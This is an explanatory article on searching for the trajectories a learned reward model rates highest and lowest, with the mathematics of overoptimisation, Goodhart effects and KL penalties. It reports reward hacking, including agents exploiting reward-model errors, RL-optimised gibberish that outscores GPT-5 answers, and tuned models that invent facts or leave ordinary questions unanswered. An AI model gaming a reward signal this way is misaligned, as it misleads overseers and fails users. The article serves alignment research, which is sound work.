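# Searching for the trajectories a learned reward model rates highest and lowest, and how the search exploits the model's errors

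## Learned reward models and the search for their extremes

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to score how good a state, a stretch of behaviour or an answer is. Developers use reward models when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Once the network is trained, a program can search for the input that the network rates highest or lowest.

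In Car Racing, a simple video game seen from above, the player steers a car along a winding track and should cover as much new road as possible while staying off the grass. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained a reward model for the game and had a program generate two imaginary drives frame by frame, the one the model rated highest and the one it rated lowest. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe the resulting clips. In the best drive the car follows the road and takes a turn, and in the worst it heads onto the grass as quickly as possible. A person watching the clips can see within seconds that the model's extremes agree with the aim of the game. If the best drive had cut across the grass, the clip would have exposed an error, and the person's label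 could have been added to the training data to correct it. The experiments replaced the person with a simulated user, a program that labelled each step by a fixed rule.

The predicted reward is the number the network outputs. The network models a person's judgement, and the true reward is what that person would assign after inspecting the case in full. Experimenters seldom have access to the true reward, so they measure a stand-in. In Car Racing, this was a rule that gave credit for each new patch of road and a penalty for leaving the road. A false positive is a case that the reward model rates much higher than its true reward, and a false negative is one that it rates much lower. A search for the highest predicted reward tends to collect false positives, because it favours inputs whose reward the model overestimates.

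### Trajectories and dynamics models

Each drive is a trajectory, a sequence of states (or observations) and actions, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. In Car Racing, a state is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and an action is three numbers, for steering, gas and brake. The predicted reward of a trajectory is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. A language model's answer is also a trajectory if each token (a word or fragment of a word) counts as an action that extends the text so far.

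To compose a drive that never happened, the program uses a dynamics model, a network trained to predict the next state or image from the current one and an action. It is also called a learned simulator or world model. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of random driving. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used recordings of people exploring a 3D game while trying to avoid its dangers. The program can generate a trajectory of any length by feeding each predicted image back in with the next action, but a person can judge the trajectory only if the images stay coherent. Rahtz and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict several steps ahead, not just the next frame.

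The dynamics model is a second network with its own errors. A trajectory can receive a high predicted reward because the reward model overestimates the reward of a possible situation, or because the dynamics model produces an impossible one.

### Three kinds of label

The simplest label is a class. For Reddy and colleagues the user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the network learns to output a probability for each. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the class the user chose. That is zero when the network was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. A fixed value for each class then turns the probabilities into a reward:

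$$\hat r = p(\text{good})\,R_{\text{good}} + p(\text{neutral})\,R_{\text{neutral}} + p(\text{unsafe})\,R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

In Car Racing the values were 10, 0 and −1, so a step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a predicted reward of 6.9. No step can score above 10 or below −1. A drive gets the highest predicted reward when the classifier is almost certain that every step is "good". Because the designers set the values, the labeller cannot decide how much an accident should count against progress. For a navigation task with a trap, Reddy and colleagues chose 1 for good and −10 for unsafe.

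Continuous scores carry more information per label. Rahtz and colleagues had contractors watch 50-frame clips and use the mouse to draw a curve between −1 and 1 rating each moment. The agent's task was to collect apples in an arena, and the instructions based the curve on the distance from the nearest visible apple, with negative values near a danger. A network learns from such curves by regression. Training shrinks the gap between its output $\hat r(o)$ for an image $o$ and the drawn value $r$, usually measured as the square $(\hat r(o) - r)^2$. An agent that maximised the drawn rewards would walk up to an apple and stand there, so Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus for eating it. An extreme can thus be wrong because the labels reward the wrong behaviour, even where the network has learned them well.

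Comparisons ask least of the labeller, who sees two clips or two answers and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

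$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_\ell)\big)$$

averaged over all the labelled pairs. In words, one subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the preferred one, converts the gap into a probability that a person would choose as this person did, and takes the negative logarithm. Equal scores mean a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the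 other. For video clips they summed the predicted reward over each clip before taking the difference. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even an obvious choice sometimes gets the wrong click.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A search for extremes can show how the answers rank, but the height of the maximum has no meaning on its own. The loss also flattens quickly as the gap between a correctly ordered pair grows. A pair that is already 6 points apart contributes only 0.0025, so training does little to determine whether the gap should be 6 or 16, and the data only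 loosely constrain the far ends of the scale.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because people gave comparisons more consistently. In tests with labels computed from the tasks' own reward functions, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores in simulated robotics, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. Neither method was consistently better in Atari games.

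### Ways of searching for the extreme

Trajectory optimisation means adjusting the actions or states of a trajectory to raise or lower its score. The most direct method follows the gradient. Rahtz and colleagues ran a sequence of actions through the dynamics model to get images, and the images through the reward model to get a score. They used the chain rule to compute how a small change in each action would alter that score, moved every action slightly in the direction that changed the score as intended, and repeated the process. Reddy and colleagues also let the optimiser adjust the states. They first compressed each Car Racing image to 32 numbers, which left far fewer values to adjust than the pixels would have.

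This method needs differentiable networks and inputs that can change by small amounts, such as steering angles, so it doesn't work directly on words. For answers of several tokens, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which takes suggestions for token swaps from the gradient and then tries them. Even with continuous inputs, the search can stop at a local peak that isn't the highest, or fail to start. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that class labels make the search harder because the optimiser may have to make large, very specific changes to the actions before the score changes at all, but their reward models trained on class labels were too poor to test this.

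A gradient search can also succeed too well and arrive at images that nobody could interpret. Reddy and colleagues counter this by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is the score of interest, such as the predicted reward, $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood of the trajectory under a model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The added term is a realism constraint: it keeps the search close to trajectories that could occur. Without it the search tends to drift out of distribution, into inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained, where its output has little behind it. In Car Racing the unconstrained drives scored better and looked less real. Too strong a constraint has a cost as well, since it can exclude the unusual but possible case where the error lies.

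Sampling searches without gradients by drawing many candidates, scoring them all and keeping the best. The agent of Rahtz and colleagues draws 128 random trajectories of 100 steps from the dynamics model, picks the one with the highest predicted total reward, carries out its first 50 actions and then samples again. Sampling needs only a source of candidates and enough computing power to score them, and the trajectories it finds are as realistic as the source. But it can easily miss rare trajectories. If those near the extreme make up one in a thousand of what the source produces, a batch of 128 has about a 12% chance of containing at least one.

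If the set of candidates is finite and small enough, a program can score all of it. Christian and colleagues did this with one-token answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. They scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. No other method is guaranteed to find the true maximum and minimum, and the guarantee covers only the chosen set. Two-token answers from the smaller vocabulary already number more than 16 billion, and the extremes among single words may not resemble those among paragraphs.

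The remaining method trains a second model to produce high-scoring outputs. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes the patterns that scored well more likely. Developers usually tune language models to human preferences in the same way. They subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model, which serves as the realism constraint for text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used this method to find errors by rewarding answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, but it needs a great many scores and a competent starting model. Because the model learns from the answers it writes, training may never reinforce the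 highest-scoring answer if the starting model would almost never produce it. Training can then settle on a lower-scoring trick that it found early.

### Inspection and control

The trajectory a search finds can be used for control, where an agent carries it out, or for inspection, where a person judges it before anything acts on it. Reward-maximising and reward-minimising queries are trajectories built to have the highest and lowest predicted reward, respectively, and then shown to a person for labelling.

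Searching for the trajectories a reward model rates highest and lowest can work almost the same way as an agent's planning. In ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues built around such queries, the user labels these trajectories, the reward model trains on the new labels, and an agent eventually plans with the finished model. For Car Racing, the queries and the agent's plans both cover 50 steps, and the optimisation algorithm Adam searches for both. Reddy and colleagues present the queries as a safer way to debug a reward model than deploying the agent and watching what it does.

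Under inspection, a false positive becomes a corrected label, but under control it leads to reward hacking, behaviour that earns high predicted reward by exploiting the model's errors instead of doing the task. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on labels collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. As it improved, it had reached situations that the early labels did not cover. Collecting labels throughout training allowed the reward model to keep up with the agent's changing behaviour. A related term, overoptimisation, refers to the stage at which further gains in predicted reward lower the true reward.

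False negatives, by contrast, are hard to notice, because an agent that seeks high predicted reward avoids behaviour the model wrongly rates as terrible. The agent therefore misses some good behaviour. Searching for the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward can reveal these errors.

A person inspecting trajectories can catch only the errors that the search for those trajectories finds. Rahtz and colleagues used gradients to build the queries and random sampling to plan, so the person and the agent were not looking at the same maxima. This is fairly safe as long as the query search is stronger than the agent's. An agent with a better optimiser, or one that starts from states the queries never covered, could find a bad trajectory that the reward model rates highly and no person has seen. The person must also be able to recognise a bad trajectory, and Reddy and colleagues doubt that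 people can do this for tasks such as managing a public transport system, where the consequences take a long time to unfold.

Labelling is slow, so researchers have looked for other signs of where a model may be wrong. A common one is disagreement among several models trained on the same task (an ensemble), which is used as a measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the three differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. A search for the highest average score can still find such an error if a person checks the result.

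### Origins

The idea of searching for a reward function's mistakes appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They observed that an agent and its reward function are in an adversarial relationship, because the agent gains from any flaw in the function, while the function is static and cannot respond. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. They worried about learned rewards in particular, because a function over many dimensions can be exploited if its values are pathologically high along just one of them. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* raises the same concern about "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

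"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that would look for scenarios the system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. This agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The proposal covers only false positives, whereas ReQueST also generates queries that minimise predicted reward. Bukharin and colleagues note that the 2016 paper did not implement the idea, and they consider its reliance on human annotators expensive.

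The search technique owes more to feature visualisation, which Reddy and colleagues cite as an inspiration. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise and use derivatives to change it step by step until a chosen neuron in an image classifier responds strongly. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that still activate the neuron. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network fail. To get recognisable pictures, they add constraints, which range from penalties on fine-grained noise to learned models of what real images look like. The stronger the constraint, the harder it is to tell whether a feature of the picture comes from the network under study or from the constraint.

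They also found that a single extreme can mislead even when nothing is wrong with it. For one neuron, plain optimisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon also activated the neuron.

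## Why the highest predicted reward is often an error

A search for the highest predicted reward tends to pick overrated candidates, even if the reward model is right on average. To see why, write the predicted reward of candidate $i$ as its true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r_i = r_i + e_i$$

Suppose that each error averages zero, so the model has no general tendency to overrate or underrate. Let $w$ be the winner, the candidate with the highest predicted reward, and let $b$ be the candidate that is truly best. The winner's predicted reward is at least as high as that of $b$, or $b$ would have won. The predicted reward of $b$ equals its true reward on average, and no candidate has a higher true reward than $b$. Therefore

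$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat r_b] \;=\; r_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r_w]$$

and the winner's average error, $\mathbb{E}[\hat r_w - r_w]$, cannot be negative. It is zero only if a truly best candidate always comes out on top.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate each option's value and recommend the option with the highest estimate. If three options have equal value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors then change which option is chosen less often. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average gap at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. At 3 apart, the analyst picks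 the best option 98% of the time.

### When true reward and error are both normal

A search usually covers far more than three candidates, and their true rewards differ. Suppose predicted reward is the sum of true reward and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicted reward then has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest predicted reward among 1,000 candidates averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because true reward and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that 4.6 on average.

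| Candidates | Winner's predicted reward | Winner's true reward | Winner's error | Highest true reward in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The last column shows the reward that a search with a perfect reward model would have found. Because of the learned model's errors, the trajectory it rates highest has a true reward about 30% below that at every batch size, but this true reward still rises as the search widens. If these errors were the only problem, more search would always help, though the true reward would rise by less than the predicted reward.

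With other variances the winner's score divides in proportion to them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for means of zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the winner's true reward is on average 80% of its predicted reward. Some candidates with high predicted rewards are underrated, but these become rarer as the predicted reward rises. With equal variances, a candidate with a predicted reward of 2.2 has about a 6% chance of having a higher true reward than predicted. At 4.6, the chance is 0.06%.

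Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the example above, halving every predicted reward would remove the disappointment, but the same candidate would still win. Shrinking changes the choice only if the analyst knows that some estimates are less reliable than others and shrinks those more.

### Errors with heavy tails

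The winner keeps improving in this example because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. For example, the chance might follow a power law and fall as $1/x^3$.

If the true reward and the error are both normal, the likeliest way for a candidate to reach a predicted reward of 20 is to get 10 from each. The normal density falls as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so this combination has a density of the order of $e^{-100}$, compared with $e^{-200}$ for 20 from one and 0 from the other. If instead the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$, an error of 20 or more occurs once in 8,000 candidates, while a true reward of 10 is as rare as before. Almost every candidate with a predicted reward of 20 therefore has a huge error and an ordinary true reward. The average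 true reward of these candidates is about 0.2, compared with 10 in the normal case. Among candidates with a predicted reward of 100, it is about 0.04, compared with 50. As the search covers more candidates, the true reward of the highest-rated one rises for a while and then falls back towards the average for all candidates.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true reward and has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and that the tail of the true reward is sufficiently lighter. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of candidates whose predicted reward exceeds a threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent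 but have light enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, the average true reward instead grows without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit.

If the trajectories the model rates highest are only average in true reward, the search is useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, further optimisation damages the true goal. They find that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

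### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers usually base the penalty that keeps a tuned language model close to its starting model on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every answer. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then maximises

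$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the tuned model will stay among answers for which the reward model is accurate.

The sum weights each answer by how often the tuned model gives it, so a bad answer adds little to the penalty if the model rarely gives it. Suppose the starting model has a $1/x^3$ chance of giving an answer with a predicted reward above $x$. The tuned model answers as before 99% of the time but gives answers scoring above 1,000 in the remaining 1%, which raises its average predicted reward by at least 10. The starting model gives such answers once in a billion times, so tuning makes them ten million times more likely, and the divergence is about $0.01 \times \log 10^7$, or 0.16 nats. If the tuned model instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times,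 the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the starting model's scores followed a standard normal distribution, the divergence from moving 1% of the answers above 1,000 would be about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if predicted reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, then for any target reward, however high, and any limit on divergence from the starting model, however small, some policy (a way of distributing probability over answers) satisfies both. If true reward has light tails, a policy that close to the starting model cannot have a much higher true reward. They call this combination catastrophic Goodhart, because predicted reward rises without limit while true reward stays where it was. They do not claim that training would find such a policy, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. If the errors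 instead have light tails and are independent of true reward, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the chat texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on the random strings were harder to classify because of an outlier. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The best string was extremely improbable and scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02,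 with a divergence of 13.35 nats.

This is decent evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models. But it concerns the tails of the scores, while the theorems concern the tails of the errors, which nobody can observe without the true reward. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

Another way to limit the drift is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. This makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the ten-million-fold increase in the example would require an $n$ of at least ten million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the predicted reward from best-of-$n$ sampling grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, even for some heavy-tailed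 rewards, though the proof does not cover power-law tails. This bound limits the predicted reward but does not determine how much of it is error.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. In their example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. But at very high scores, candidates from that middle range with large errors are much more common than candidates whose true reward is that high. As the search selects for higher scores, the average true reward of the top scorers therefore cannot settle above 1.

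If larger errors coincide with lower true reward, the result is worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses one such case, where the true reward of the selected candidates falls to zero, its lowest possible value, and falls faster when the tails are lighter.

Questions with right and wrong answers allow a simpler calculation. Suppose that correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Best-of-$n$ sampling first improves and then deteriorates, because the highest of many scores depends more on the spread than on the average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one if both kinds of score are normal:

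$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with $c$ for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, it comes at about 7. The formula is an approximation for large $n$, so the 7 means only that the crossover comes after very few samples.

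### Leaving the training data

So far, the candidates came from a fixed source, and the search only chose among them. A gradient search constructs its own candidates, which can fall in regions where no labels have corrected the reward model. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and the data has no far longer answers that could contradict this.

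Inputs with many dimensions make the problem worse. A Car Racing image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them by a full unit would change the predicted reward by only 0.05. A gradient search can shift every number by an imperceptible 0.01 in whichever direction raises the prediction, for a total gain of about 6 points. Shifting each number by 0.01 in a random direction would typically change the prediction by less than 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. Ordinary images almost never contain such a coordinated shift, so training does little to make the network less sensitive to it. Another benefit of compressing the images to 32 numbers before the search, as Reddy and colleagues did, is that the search has far fewer numbers to shift.

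Reinforcement learning can also produce text unlike the reward model's training data if nothing keeps its outputs close to ordinary text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers, then replaced the tokens according to a fixed random table, turning the answers into gibberish. They trained the language model on a reward model's scores for the gibberish, without a KL penalty. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48 and the optimised gibberish 43.78. All 800 gibberish responses in the evaluation scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

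Strings of random tokens, by contrast, averaged −3.42, and none beat GPT-5, so an unfamiliar input alone is not enough to get a high score. Most gibberish scores badly, as it should, but the search finds the rare kinds that the model greatly overrates. A KL penalty would count heavily against such text, since an ordinary language model almost never writes it. Disagreement between separately trained reward models can also signal an error, though Bukharin and colleagues found it informative only when it was large.

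### What each extreme can reveal

The same reasoning applies to the minimum with the signs reversed. In the normal example, the lowest-rated of 1,000 candidates has a predicted reward of −4.6 but a true reward of −2.3. The search therefore finds false positives at the maximum and false negatives at the minimum.

A person who inspects an extreme may not notice the error. The highest-rated of 1,000 candidates in that example is overrated by 2.3 points, but it is still better than about 99% of all candidates, so someone watching it would label it as good. To discover that it is overrated, they would have to score it on the model's scale. Errors that are easy to recognise, such as gibberish or a car on the grass, come from heavy tails, from dependence between error and true reward, or from unfamiliar inputs. A maximum that looks good is still reassuring. If the search has really found the highest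 predicted reward, every remaining false positive scores lower, and an agent that can carry out the best trajectory has no reason to prefer one of them.

Searching for the trajectories with the highest and lowest predicted reward is unlikely to reveal an error in the middle of the scale. Suppose a good state has a reward of 1, a neutral state 0 and an unsafe state −10, and the model predicts 0 for an unsafe state. The error is 10 points on a scale that spans 11, but the highest-scoring trajectory stays in states the model rates as good, and the lowest-scoring one goes to states it already correctly rates as unsafe. An agent on its way to a goal loses no predicted reward by crossing the misjudged state and may walk straight through it, as can happen with the unlabelled trap in ReQueST's navigation task. The search for the highest-scoring trajectory would expose the error only if the state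 happened to lie on the best route.

### Measured curves

Testing the theory requires measuring true reward as the search gets stronger, and human labels are too expensive for this. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labeller with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and scored those answers with the gold model, using its score as a stand-in for true reward.

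They searched with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. They fitted a formula to each curve:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from it. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and a $d$ of 2.4. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement reverses. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is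 four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

The normal example gives almost a straight line on this scale. The winner's true reward is between 0.92 and 0.96 times $d$ for all three batch sizes, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1 and a $\beta$ close to zero. A $\beta$ well above zero therefore has some cause besides ordinary selection of noise. Gao and colleagues expect that it mostly reflects answers unlike the training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true reward are not independent, and leave open the possibility that the reward models in the experiment had heavy-tailed errors. We cannot tell from the curves alone which explanation is right.

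Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores began to fall later. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence whether the language model being tuned had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

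"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty allowed a higher predicted reward at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty stopped training early, though the paper cautions that this finding could depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so divergence can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods search.

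*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that tune a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A high maximum predicted reward has also remained a poor sign of quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each selected their highest-scoring answer from up to 405 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. The answers selected by the standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest predicted rewards of the three sets but the lowest scores from a gold model.

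Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning resembles the selection argument. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about any others, so even a perfect use of the data can do no better than to pick the best of $2M$ answers. If their true rewards are normal, the best of them grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, which is a strong simplification.

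To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Proportional growth explained only 57%, so the data rule it out. For larger models trained on noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better than the logarithm. More labels therefore help slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only a quarter. The rule also suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with $\log M$, since permitting more than that risks overoptimisation.

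Collecting new labels during training may help more than starting with a larger set. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tried this with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained.

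The true reward is less certain to fall eventually than the 2022 curves suggest. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned two language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward was unmatched by a gain in the gold score. This is close to the half in the normal example, but that example predicts a constant share, whereas in one run the unmatched share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. The gold score stopped improving partway through training, and almost all later gains in predicted reward were error. The gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

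Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the KL penalty, and a run with a weaker penalty showed a larger fall than runs with stronger ones. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments. The two sets of results are compatible if the penalty acts like early stopping and halts training near the peak.

Behaviour can change markedly while the gold score stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked their tuned models about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Models tuned against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those tuned against another did so in 17% to 30%, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Their errors clearly followed patterns that models could learn in training, unlike the independent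 noise in the normal example.

### When the maximum can be trusted

Small errors do little damage if they are small for every trajectory the search can reach. If no error exceeds $\delta$ in either direction, the true reward of the highest-rated trajectory is at most $2\delta$ below the best available, because the model may overrate that trajectory by $\delta$ and underrate the best one by $\delta$. This holds for any distribution and any amount of search. A low average error on test data does not establish such a bound, because the search may reach trajectories unlike those in the test data. For example, the top model on RewardBench 2 rated gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

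Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails and so closes the loophole in the KL penalty. But the Car Racing classifier, whose scale runs from −1 to 10, can still be wrong by 11 points if it is certain that driving on the grass is good. A bound also misrepresents a true reward that is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program whose reward should be proportional to its profit. If its designers limit the reward in both directions, the program has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

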